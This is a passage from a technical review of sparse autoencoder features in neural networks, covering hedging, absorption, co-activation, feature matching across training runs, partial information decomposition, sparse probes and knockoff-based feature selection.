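One way to detect hedging is to enlarge the dictionary and see whether the old features change. Chanin and colleagues added one feature to an autoencoder with 8,192 features on Gemma-2-2B and continued training. The new feature fired on web-page code that loads style sheets. Of the old features, the one for "rel", an attribute used in links to style sheets and other files, lost the most of the new feature's direction. When they added 64 features to dictionaries of various sizes, hedging was much lower in larger dictionaries but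 still present at 65,536 features. Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, so changing the size reduces one problem but worsens the other.

### One quantity spread over several features

A feature has a single decoder direction, but a network may need a plane or a larger space to represent one quantity. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) mentions the days of the week, which other researchers have used to argue against treating every concept as a single direction.

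Suppose an autoencoder represents a quantity that runs around a circle, like the time of day, using six features whose decoder directions are 60 degrees apart. Using the two nearest features rebuilds a point on the circle with the least total activation. Halfway between them, each has an activation of about 0.58. If the inputs are spread evenly around the circle, each feature fires on a third of them and neighbouring features fire together on a sixth. Neighbours then have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 and a phi of 0.25. The other nine of the 15 pairs never fire together and have a phi of −0.5, even though all six features describe the same quantity.

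Researchers can recognise this arrangement by varying the quantity gradually and plotting the activations against each other. Between two neighbouring positions, one activation rises as the other falls, much as in the "some of" and "all of" cluster. By contrast, features for separate concepts such as "wheel" and "road" can both be strongly active at once. Another clue is that all six decoder directions lie in one plane.

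### A large component that many features share

The few very large activations that make a model's most important features hard to reproduce also cause features to fire together. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied, these activations lie along a direction that accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance. Each dictionary uses between 38 and 106 features, about 1% of those that ever fire, to reconstruct the large component along this direction.

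In GPT-2, about 65 features are partly aligned with a shared direction. On a token with extremely large activations, features with at least that degree of alignment fill about 63 of the 64 available places, so nearly all of them fire at once. The parts of their contributions outside the shared direction can cancel out. The features all signal that the token is one of the few with huge activations, often the first in the text, and this signal carries very little information about the text's content.

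The training objective affects whether the large component is represented by one feature or split between two. Suppose two features have decoder directions at 60 degrees to the component, on opposite sides of it. Each adds only half of its activation along the component, so building a length of 10 takes an activation of 10 from each, or 20 in total. A single aligned feature needs only 10. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the single feature, but TopK alone has no such penalty. Adding one does not reliably prevent partly aligned features. When Delisle and Tan added one to TopK training on GPT-2, the number of these features rose from 65 to 1,307.

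A simple check is to recompute the co-activation scores without the first token of each text. Leaving out this token lowers the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B because other tokens also have huge activations. Delisle and Tan use two other remedies when ranking features by importance, and both would also suit co-activation. The first excludes every feature whose squared cosine similarity with the direction is at least 0.01, which removes 0.7 to 3.9% of the features. The second removes the direction from the activations before training the autoencoder.

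Image networks can have the same problem. In the base version of DINOv2, one direction accounts for 96.2% of the variance of the patch activations. Adding extra tokens for storing intermediate results reduces this to about 4%.

### Related features that fire in different contexts

An autoencoder can also split a concept between features that have little chance to fire together. In their study of absorption, Chanin and colleagues found one feature in Gemma-2-2B for tokens that begin with a lowercase l and another for those that begin with a capital L. Both features respond to the same letter, but a token can't begin with both its lowercase and capital forms.

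Zhang and Wang describe two features that have similar decoder directions but rarely fire together, in an autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the language model Pythia-160M. One fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". The cosine similarity is 0.74 between their decoder directions but only 0.21 between their encoder weights. The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together on only 7 tokens, a Jaccard similarity of 0.019.

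Rare features tend to have low Jaccard scores whatever they represent, so this number needs careful interpretation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares each feature with 20 random sets of inputs of the same size, and such sets routinely score below 0.1. The pair in Pythia-160M would score only 57/316, or 0.18, even if the rarer feature fired only when the more frequent one did. With these firing counts, we would expect 7 joint firings by chance in a sample of about 2,600 tokens, and fewer in a larger sample. So if the sample was larger than that, the two features fire together more often than unrelated features would, even though they nearly always fire separately.

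The two features also have similar effects. Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction, at the same strength, to the activations on 18 prompts where neither feature was firing. On average, one addition raised the score of their chosen target word, "aim", by 0.56 and the other raised it by 0.61. They call this pattern feature sharding, meaning that the autoencoder has several features for nearly the same direction and the context determines which one fires. Across many autoencoders, about 21.5% of the pairs with similar decoder directions fired mostly at different positions. In another 15.3%, one feature fired mostly where the other also fired.

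The context can also be the type of input. The CLIP network places images and captions in one shared space. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that when standard autoencoders were trained on both together, most features fired mainly on images or mainly on captions. A "zebra" feature for images and one for captions would never fire together, because each input is either an image or a caption. Pairing each image with its own caption would reveal the connection, since one feature should fire on the image when the other fires on the caption.

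### How the encoder affects co-activation

Different encoders can produce different co-activation even when the decoder directions are the same. Suppose two features have decoder directions d₁ and d₂ with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the activation vector is x = 3d₁. For simplicity, let the encoder weights equal the decoder directions, with no constants.

- A standard encoder computes 3 for the first feature and 2.7 for the second. Both are above zero, so both fire.
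- TopK also lets both fire if these are among the k largest values. With k = 1, only the first does.
- Matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing, picks the feature that best matches x, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what is left. Subtracting 3d₁ leaves nothing, so the second feature stays silent.

In the first two cases, the rebuilt vector would be almost twice as long as it should be if both features fired. Training would have to correct this by changing the encoder weights, which is one way features with similar decoder directions can end up firing in different contexts. But neither objective discourages all duplication. If two features have identical decoder directions, merging them leaves the total activation unchanged, so the standard penalty stays the same. Under TopK, merging them does help if they fire together, because it frees a place for another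 feature.

After each step of matching pursuit, the remainder of the activation vector is orthogonal to the feature just chosen, so a similar feature can explain little of it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* builds an autoencoder on this method and finds that its dictionaries contain more overlapping directions than standard ones, while the features that fire on the same input overlap less. Standard autoencoders show the opposite pattern. Changing the encoder may therefore weaken, or even reverse, the relationship between co-activation and similar decoder directions.

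The same study tested whether encoders preserve the link between a general concept and its special cases. Its artificial data had 20 concepts, including 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Standard and BatchTopK autoencoders both showed absorption. A third type, the Matryoshka autoencoder, must reconstruct the input from nested subsets of its features, starting with a small one. This makes it harder for a general feature to stop firing on special cases. The Matryoshka autoencoder sometimes avoided absorption, but it gave the children of one parent directions that partly opposed each other. Its smallest subsets also behave like narrow dictionaries and mix correlated concepts, as Chanin and colleagues show in their work on hedging.

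The matching pursuit autoencoder recovered the parents and children correctly when the directions of siblings were unrelated or moderately similar, so the features for a parent and its child fired together, as the concepts did. It didn't recover them correctly when the correlation between siblings was 0.9. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder, because the other autoencoders had to meet a target of 1.36 active features per input. Matching pursuit could keep adding features until almost nothing was left to explain, so absorption offered it less benefit.

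Features can fire together without sharing a concept, as those for "wheel" and "road" can. They can also share a concept without ever firing together, as the image and caption features for "zebra" would.

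## When two features make the same contribution

Two features are interchangeable at a layer if they add nearly the same vector to its activations on each input. Besides firing on the same inputs, they must have similar decoder directions and fire about equally strongly. Later layers then receive nearly the same activations whichever feature a researcher removes.

### The difference between two contributions

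Suppose features A and B have activations aₜ and bₜ on input t, and decoder directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1. Their contributions on that input differ by aₜd₁ − bₜd₂. The squared length of this difference is

aₜ² + bₜ² − 2aₜbₜ(d₁·d₂)

Adding this up over all inputs and dividing by the sum of the aₜ² gives the difference relative to the size of A's own contributions:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

The name comes from Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. The formula depends on three numbers:

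- c is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions.
- ρ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across inputs, Σaₜbₜ/√(Σaₜ² · Σbₜ²).
- r is the ratio of the activation norms, √(Σbₜ²/Σaₜ²), which shows how strong B is overall compared with A.

Co-activation affects only ρ. Some simple cases show how much the other two matter:

| Case | c | ρ | r | Layer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
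| Identical contributions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same direction and pattern, B half as strong | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Same direction, activations overlap partly | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect co-activation, directions at right angles | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If B never fired, r would be 0 and the layer error would be 1. So replacing A with a feature that always fires with it, equally strongly but at right angles to it, gives a larger layer error than removing A and putting nothing in its place.

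When r = 1, cρ must be at least 0.875 for the layer error to be at most 0.25. If the directions and the activations are equally similar, both cosines must be at least 0.94.

Features A and B of the invented example, which each fired on 200 images and together on 160, would usually not meet this standard even if their directions were identical. If every activation is 1 when a feature fires, ρ is 160/200 = 0.8 and the layer error is 0.4. With the same firing table but activations of 1 and 3, the error is 0.86 if one feature is strong where the other is weak on the shared images, and 0.10 if both are strong on the same ones.

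The inputs in this calculation have to be the units the autoencoder adds contributions to, usually tokens or image patches. The two "grass" features for different parts of a lawn have a ρ of 0 on single patches, so their layer error is at least 1.

### Features in a second training run

Two autoencoders trained on the same layer from different random weights are a natural place to look for interchangeable features, because both have to reconstruct the same activations. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features recurred for Llama 3 8B. For the smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features in each autoencoder, 42% recurred. Even among nine autoencoders for that model, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

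A feature with a clear label may not recur in another run. One of the features without a counterpart fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing well. Its closest available partner in the other run fires on characters inside longer words, and the two features have a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

The type of autoencoder strongly affects how many features reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if its decoder direction reappeared in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On GPT-2, 81% of a standard autoencoder's features were stable and 0.3% were unstable. A TopK autoencoder with about the same number of active features reconstructed the activations better, but 52% of its features were stable and 10% were unstable. Even with more training, the unstable share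 levelled off at about 8%.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested a possible cause of this instability on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, so each run may learn a different set. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

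Findings about a layer can be stable even when single features are not. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve equations from physics, and its matched features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 across autoencoder runs. It nevertheless reports that retraining the networks themselves had little effect on its measure of how localised the features' causal effects are.

### Removing a feature and its match

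Comparing directions doesn't show whether two matched features do the same thing in the network, so Li compared the effects of removing them. The experiment used two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, the latter trained on images paired with text. It had three settings, each a different combination of network, layer and dictionary size, with five autoencoders per setting. Li sampled 128 features from each autoencoder and paired each feature with its match in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. The matching was one-to-one and maximized the overall similarity of the pairs' decoder directions.

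For each pair, Li subtracted the first feature's contribution from the layer and recorded how the network's output changed for every patch. Li then did the same with the matching feature, starting again from the original activations. The output error is the squared difference between the two changes, divided by the squared size of the first change. A pair passes the output test if this error is at most 0.25.

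| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in each autoencoder | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Pairs with close directions | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Pairs that passed | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |

Two features have "close directions" here if the cosine similarity is above 0.7 for both their decoder directions and their encoder weights, which is nearly the standard that Paulo and Belrose use for a shared feature. Every pair that passed the test had close directions, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with close directions failed it. Counting features with similar directions can therefore considerably overstate how many are interchangeable.

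The order of the settings does not depend on the choice of 0.25 as the limit. The shares were 7.5%, 34% and 61% with a limit of 0.1, and 16%, 46% and 75% with a limit of 0.5. The reason the settings differ is less clear. The autoencoders for layer 6 were much less sparse than those for layer 11 of DINOv2, with 552 features active per patch compared with 76, and edits at layer 6 also pass through more of the network.

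Three controls show that the test is hard to pass, since no pair passed in any of them. In the first, Li replaced the second autoencoder with one whose decoder directions stayed random (3,200 pairs per setting). In the second, Li kept the trained autoencoders but gave each feature another feature's match (1,536 pairs per setting). In the third, Li copied each autoencoder, kept all its decoder directions and swapped the encoder weights among the features, so that every feature had a partner with exactly the same direction (c = 1) that fired on different patches.

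Li tested whether many pairs failed because a feature in one autoencoder corresponds to several features in the other, by fitting a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second autoencoder's features to the first feature's contribution. This raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 at layer 6 of DINOv2, and from 1,790 to 1,852 at layer 11. In each setting, at most 11 more of the pairs without close directions passed. Even if two autoencoders cover the same region of activation space, one may be unable to reproduce a particular feature of the other, because its features must also fire on the right patches.

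### Predicting the result from the layer

The output test requires running the later layers for every removal, so Li also tried two ways to predict its result with less computation. The "cosine rule" predicts a pass if the cosine similarity is at least 0.96 between the decoder directions and at least 0.71 between the encoder weights. The "layer rule" predicts a pass if the layer error, measured on a separate set of images, is at most 0.25.

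Both rules were accurate. Across the three settings, the cosine rule was wrong on 57, 66 and 86 of the 2,560 pairs, and the layer rule on 34, 23 and 34. For comparison, always predicting failure at layer 6 of DINOv2 would have been wrong on 304 pairs.

Li chose the limit of 0.25, the control with random directions and the cosine rule before measuring these settings, and used a fourth setting to choose the cosine rule's two thresholds. Li added the layer rule and the control with exchanged matches after seeing the results, so the comparison between the rules is weaker evidence than the pass rates. But the layer rule also did better on 500 new images and on a second sample of features, where it was wrong on 32 to 38 pairs per setting, compared with 58 to 63 for the cosine rule.

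Li planned to check whether the output test adds anything to the cosine rule, but the result was inconclusive. The check met its criterion in one setting, by a single pair, and in no setting on the new images. Li also planned to test whether features that passed kept the same name in the other autoencoder, but more than 90% of features had no usable name.

On the new images, a rule based on ρ alone was wrong on only 41, 57 and 45 pairs. Li had already chosen the pairs for their similar directions, so this result does not show that similar activations are enough for two features to make the same contribution. Co-activating features from the same autoencoder have not been selected this way, and if the directions of two such features are at right angles, the layer error is 2 even when ρ is 1.

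A pair can have a small layer error but a large output error. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451 on images that were not used to select it. The later layers must have amplified the difference between the two contributions more than they amplified the first contribution. The reverse also happens. Eight pairs had layer and output errors on opposite sides of 0.25 in every half of the two earlier image sets, and in six of them the layer error was above 0.25 and the output error was below it.

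The output most relevant to classification is the single vector per image that a classifier would use. Li measured this too, without attaching a classifier, and found that 13% to 69% of pairs passed. The layer rule was wrong on 44 to 93 pairs per setting, so it was less reliable for this vector than for the output as a whole.

### Comparing features by their effects

A feature adds the same direction to the layer whenever it fires, but its effect on the output can vary from input to input. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed single features from Gemma-2-2B on up to 64 inputs each and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. They checked whether each feature's changes pointed in a consistent direction across inputs.

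Few features had consistent effects. Among those selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in, the effects were consistent for 5 of 7,715 features in a standard autoencoder, 14 of 1,167 in a TopK one and 6 of 1,750 in a Matryoshka one. Hoang and colleagues also selected 239 features that fired throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and only 3 of these had consistent effects. They point out that a feature involved in copying has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

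Two features should therefore be compared on the same inputs, because averaging may hide most of their effects. But these results concern the scores of the entire vocabulary, whereas a decision margin between two words is a single number. A feature could raise that margin on every input while its effects on all other words vary.

Features that fire at the same position can also differ greatly in their effect on a particular word. Liu and Deng selected features whose weights linked them to a specific group of words, and paired each with a feature of matched norm that fired at the same position but lacked such a link. They removed each feature and measured the change in the score of the word most closely associated with the linked feature. Across layers of two language models, the median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the linked features and 0.02 to 0.13 for their partners. The partners may have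 affected other words, which this comparison does not measure.

Co-activation also only weakly predicts how features in different layers affect one another. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), removing a feature in one layer tended to have a larger effect on features in the next layer that had similar activations. This held for every similarity measure tested, but the relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity.

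Comparisons between different networks also give mixed results. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a single dictionary for several language models and finds that a shared feature tends to have related effects in each model, though the agreement is far from perfect. It concludes that the features share some function but are not causally equivalent.

### Different contributions, same decision

If two features make the same contribution on every input, removing either one must have the same effect, whatever the later layers compute. But removing either one can also have the same effect when their contributions differ. With a linear last layer, the margin depends only on a contribution's component along w − v, the difference between the weights of the two classes. In a layer of 768 numbers, two contributions can therefore differ in 767 independent directions and still affect the margin equally. The same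 is approximately true for a deeper layer, for small changes around a given input.

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) apply this argument to steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If some direction has no effect on the output, adding it to a steering vector produces a different vector with the same effect. In two language models, they used two methods to derive a pair of vectors for each of five traits, such as formality. The cosine similarity within pairs ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores of the resulting texts differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is good evidence of equal effects only where steering clearly changes the text, because two vectors that did almost nothing would also produce similar scores.

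Two features can contribute equally to a classifier's decision even when neither could replace the other at the layer. Suppose a "wheel" feature and a "road" feature have decoder directions at right angles, and each adds 0.5 to the margin of "car" over "boat" per unit of activation. If they always fire together and equally strongly, their layer error is 2, yet removing either one lowers the margin by the same amount.

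## Shared information about the class

Two features can fire on exactly the same inputs, and even make the same contribution to the layer, without carrying any information about the class, while two that never fire together can determine it completely. Information theory lets us compare such pairs by measuring how much knowing which features fire reduces uncertainty about the class.

### Entropy and mutual information

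Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, give the standard definitions. Let Y be the class of an input and p(y) the share of inputs in class y. The entropy of the class, measured in bits, is

H(Y) = Σ p(y)·log₂(1/p(y))

Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit. If one class makes up 90% of the inputs, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because the class is easier to guess. The conditional entropy H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows whether feature A fires. The mutual information between A and the class is the reduction in uncertainty:

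I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

I(Y; A) is zero if feature A fires equally often in every class, and it never exceeds H(Y). The joint information I(Y; A, B) is the reduction in uncertainty about the class Y from knowing whether each of the two features fires.

For two equally common classes, the information from one feature depends only on its two firing rates, p in one class and q in the other. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, uses the formula

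I(Y; A) = h((p + q)/2) − ½h(p) − ½h(q)

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. A feature that fires on 80% of one class and 10% of the other gives 0.99 − 0.36 − 0.23 = 0.40 bits.

The formula doesn't account for how strongly a feature fires, so it can miss information. If a feature fires on every image, with an activation of 1 in one class and 3 in the other, knowing that it fires gives 0 bits about the class, but knowing its activation gives 1 bit.

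The class Y can be the true label or the classifier's decision, which differ when the classifier makes a mistake. High mutual information between a feature and the decision doesn't show that the network uses the feature to make that decision.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mutual information doesn't show whether A and B carry the same information about the class. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the joint information into four parts. Redundant information is available from either feature, each feature may have unique information that the other lacks, and synergistic information is available only from the two together. The parts must satisfy three equations:

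- I(Y; A) = redundant + unique to A
- I(Y; B) = redundant + unique to B
- I(Y; A, B) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts separately, usually the redundant one. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and report no consensus on which is best. Some of the properties researchers want from such a measure are also incompatible with one another.

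The equations do determine the difference between redundancy and synergy. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, write it in two equivalent ways:

redundant − synergistic = I(Y; A) + I(Y; B) − I(Y; A, B) = I(A; B) − I(A; B|Y)

Here I(A; B) is the information the features share, and I(A; B|Y) is the average information they share within a class. If a measure keeps all four parts non-negative, its value for the redundancy must be at least I(A; B) − I(A; B|Y) and at most the information the weaker feature carries about the class.

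### Four pairs of features

Four invented pairs show how little co-activation reveals about class information. Each data set has 1,000 inputs, half in each class.

| Pair | Phi overall | Phi within each class | Bits from one feature | Bits from both | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two "watermark" features | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Wheel" and "road" | 0.49 | 0 and 0 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.18–0.40 | 0–0.21 |
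| "Husky" and "poodle" | −0.33 | −1 in dogs | 0.31 | 1 | 0–0.31 | 0.38–0.69 |
| "Singular noun" and "singular verb" | 0 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two "watermark" features fire on the same 200 photographs, 100 from each class. Knowing whether one fires removes all uncertainty about the other, so they share 0.72 bits of information. But the two classes are equally likely whether or not the features fire.

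In a set of 500 cars and 500 boats, "wheel" and "road" each fire on 80% of cars and 10% of boats, independently within each class. They fire together on 325 images (320 cars and 5 boats), compared with about 203 expected if they were unrelated across the whole set. Within each class, they fire together exactly as often as expected by chance, so the class accounts for all of the excess co-activation. The second feature still adds evidence, because the image shows a car 89% of the time when "wheel" fires and 98% of the time when both fire. Together, the features give 0.61 bits of information about the class, less than twice the 0.40 bits each gives alone, because their information overlaps.

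The "husky" feature fires on half of the dogs and the "poodle" feature on the other half, while neither fires on cats. If "husky" does not fire, the image may still show a poodle, so one feature alone gives only 0.31 bits about the class. Together, the two features identify the class of every image, because if neither fires, the image is a cat. Grouping features by co-activation would separate these two because they never fire together, even though both are evidence for "dog".

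For the last pair, the class is the exclusive-or of the two features. Suppose the inputs are short sentences such as "The teacher is here" and "The teachers is here", with all four combinations of singular and plural equally common. The class is whether the noun and verb agree. Each feature fires on half of the grammatical sentences and half of the ungrammatical ones, so neither alone gives any information about the class. Together they determine it, since a sentence is ungrammatical when exactly one fires.

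Adding up single-feature values can therefore overstate or understate the information that features provide together. Morise adds these values over all features to measure how far apart two sets of text are, and uses the result to design steering vectors. For "wheel" and "road", the sum is 0.79 bits, more than the pair provides. For "husky" and "poodle", it is 0.62 bits, less than the pair provides, and for the two grammar features it is 0.

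### How the split depends on the measure

The information about "dog" in "husky" and "poodle" can count as entirely redundant or not redundant at all, depending on the measure. One widely used measure, BROJA, is named after the initials of its five authors. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024) give its definition in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*. The unique information in feature A is the smallest amount of information about the class that A adds to feature B, across all joint distributions in which each feature, taken separately, has its actual relationship with the class.

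"Husky" and "poodle" have the same firing rates in each class, so the distributions BROJA allows include one in which they fire on the same dogs. In that distribution, "husky" adds no information about the class to what "poodle" provides. BROJA therefore divides the features' 1 bit of information about the class into 0.31 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.69 bits of synergy, even though the features never fire together. Hi-Fi, the measure that Van Santen and colleagues place at the other end of the range, divides the same bit into no redundancy, 0.31 bits unique to each feature and 0.38 bits of synergy.

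Other measures also produce odd results. *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (Griffith and Ho, 2014) considers two independent bits and a target that records both. Williams and Beer's original measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, because it compares how much information each source provides without checking whether it is the same information. A different measure gives no redundancy between two sources that disagree on only one input in 1,000, although either source provides 0.99 bits about the target.

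Reporting the three mutual informations and the range of redundancy they allow is therefore safer than reporting a single value for redundancy. In the 800 random distributions that Van Santen and colleagues examined, BROJA redundancy and synergy were both positive in 91 to 100% of cases, depending on the type of distribution, so a positive BROJA redundancy is weak evidence that two features have anything special in common. A difference of zero between redundancy and synergy is also ambiguous, because large amounts of both may cancel out.

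The amounts also depend on the data. Marks and colleagues trained on biographies of male professors and female nurses, in which gender and profession each determined the label. All the information they gave about the label was therefore redundant under any measure that keeps the parts non-negative. On the balanced set, gender gave no information about profession. Halder and colleagues found a similar problem in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The background had more unique information about the type of bird than the bird had information of any kind. Weighting the images to correct the imbalance greatly reduced the unique information in the background. To make these estimates, they assigned each image to one of a small number of groups, which may have discarded detail about the birds.

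### Checking co-activation within each class

Researchers who find that two features fire together should compute the same score again within each class, because comparing the results shows whether redundancy or synergy is greater. Redundancy is greater if the features share more information over the whole data set than within classes, and synergy is greater if they share less.

For "wheel" and "road", phi falls from 0.49 to 0 within each class, so only the class links these features. The two "watermark" features keep a phi of 1, so something other than the class makes them fire together. The grammar features have a phi of 0 over the whole set because their perfect correlations within each class run in opposite directions and cancel out. The four clusters in the driving model would be good candidates for this check because they closely match the route intent, so two features in the "left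 turn" cluster may be unrelated within left-turn scenes.

The check has some limits:

- In a class of 500 independent images, the phi of two unrelated features typically differs from zero by about 0.04, so small values mean little.
- A class can contain subclasses. Two features for poodles will fire together within "dog" even if they are unrelated among poodles.
- Sorting inputs by class can create a correlation. Suppose A and B fire independently, each on half of the images, and the class is whether both fire. Among the images where they don't both fire, phi is −0.5.

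The last problem matters especially when Y is the classifier's decision. A classifier with the "both" rule would sort images this way, and two unrelated features would then appear negatively correlated among the images it rejects.

### Single features and sparse probes

When researchers compute mutual information for every feature in a large dictionary, some features will always look informative. Estimates from limited data tend to be too high, and Wibral and colleagues recommend comparing them with estimates from surrogate data, such as the same activations with shuffled labels. If 16,000 frequently firing features were all unrelated to the class, the highest estimate from 100 labelled images would typically be about 0.1 bits. Researchers therefore need to test the features they select on inputs they did not use to select them.

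In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained sparse probes, which are classifiers that use only a few features, on 113 two-class text data sets with topics ranging from grammar to front-page headlines. They ran each text through the language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations on the last token. They then ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128.

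The probes were evaluated by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen member of the class a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. If each feature were used alone and counted only as firing or silent, "wheel" would have an AUC of 0.85, "husky" 0.75 and "singular noun" 0.5.

For comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the raw activations. For each data set, they chose the method with the best validation score, once with the sparse probes among the options and once without. They chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also found no average benefit with as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, or up to half of the labels flipped.

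A high score needs interpretation, because the most informative single features carried information about the label that had little to do with what the label was supposed to measure. One feature had an AUC of 0.82 for telling text by ChatGPT from text by people, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that data set, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another feature identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.782, although it fired on strings of numbers.

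A sensible feature can also stop being informative when the data change. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

Errors in the labels can make a feature look worse than it is. One feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text had an AUC of 0.76 on a standard grammar data set, but many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels were indeed ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels. On the contradicted examples, the feature did better than a 128-feature probe and a logistic regression on raw activations. The logistic regression also revealed the labelling errors, so finding them did not require an autoencoder.

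The comparison depends considerably on the baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each feature's highest activation in the text, sparse probes won on 19.6% of data sets, compared with 2.2% when they used only the last token. The 19.6% fell to 8.7% once the baselines included a probe that learned which tokens to weight most. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that studies with more favourable results used different features, ways of combining tokens, classifiers and baselines, so the results need not conflict.

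The gap between features and ordinary probes remains even when the labels are correct. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations, whose underlying concepts are known. It scores detection of the 4,096 most frequent concepts by F1, which is high only when there are few missed cases and few false alarms. Probes trained on the raw activations averaged 0.974, while the best type of autoencoder reached about 0.88.

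### Co-activating features in a sparse probe

A sparse probe can leave out a feature that is as informative as the ones it keeps. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the image features that match a concept, selects the shortest part of a ranked list, up to 64 features, with which a probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe trained on all features. In the car example, "wheel" alone gives 85% accuracy, and "wheel" and "road" together give 88.5%. "Wheel" meets the 95% criterion, so the probe would leave out "road", even though it also provides 0.40 bits of information about the class.

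Penalties on a probe's weights have a similar effect. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains logistic regressions with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. If two features always have the same activation, the fit and the penalty are the same whether one feature has all the weight or they share it. If one feature is always twice as strong as the other, it needs only half the weight for the same fit, so using it alone gives a smaller penalty. The detectors avoid this bias by first dividing each feature by its typical size. But a feature with a weight of zero may still contain information about the class.

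Ranking features one at a time has the opposite weakness. "Singular noun" and "singular verb" have the same average activation in both classes, so Kantamneni and colleagues' ranking would put them at the bottom. Even a logistic regression given both features could classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, because it only adds up weighted activations. A probe would need a term for the product of the two features to recover the full bit.

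### Selecting features with knockoffs

Knockoffs are a statistical method for selecting many features at once while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant. Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, used them to select concepts for explaining image classifiers. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to autoencoder features. The method has four steps:

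1. Generate an artificial counterpart for each feature, its knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with the other features as the originals do, but the procedure that generates them never uses the class labels.
2. Train one logistic regression on the features and their knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, compute W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Select the features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t)/(the number with W ≥ t) is at most the target rate.

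The last step works because an irrelevant feature is equally likely to have a larger or smaller weight than its knockoff. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive values are due to chance.

Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for the output of the fourth layer of Pythia-70M. The method needs more examples than features, so he kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of them, at a threshold of 0.158. The rule in the last step allows at most 11 features with a W of −0.158 or lower. If the false discovery rate were 10%, about 13 of the 129 would be irrelevant.

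That guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which includes negative values, whereas autoencoder features are often exactly zero and never negative. He reports that the average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, but such a gap is inevitable when features are selected for a high W. The logistic regression's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences used to train it, and the results come from a single random set of knockoffs. A stronger test would repeat the selection with several sets and check the chosen features on new reviews.

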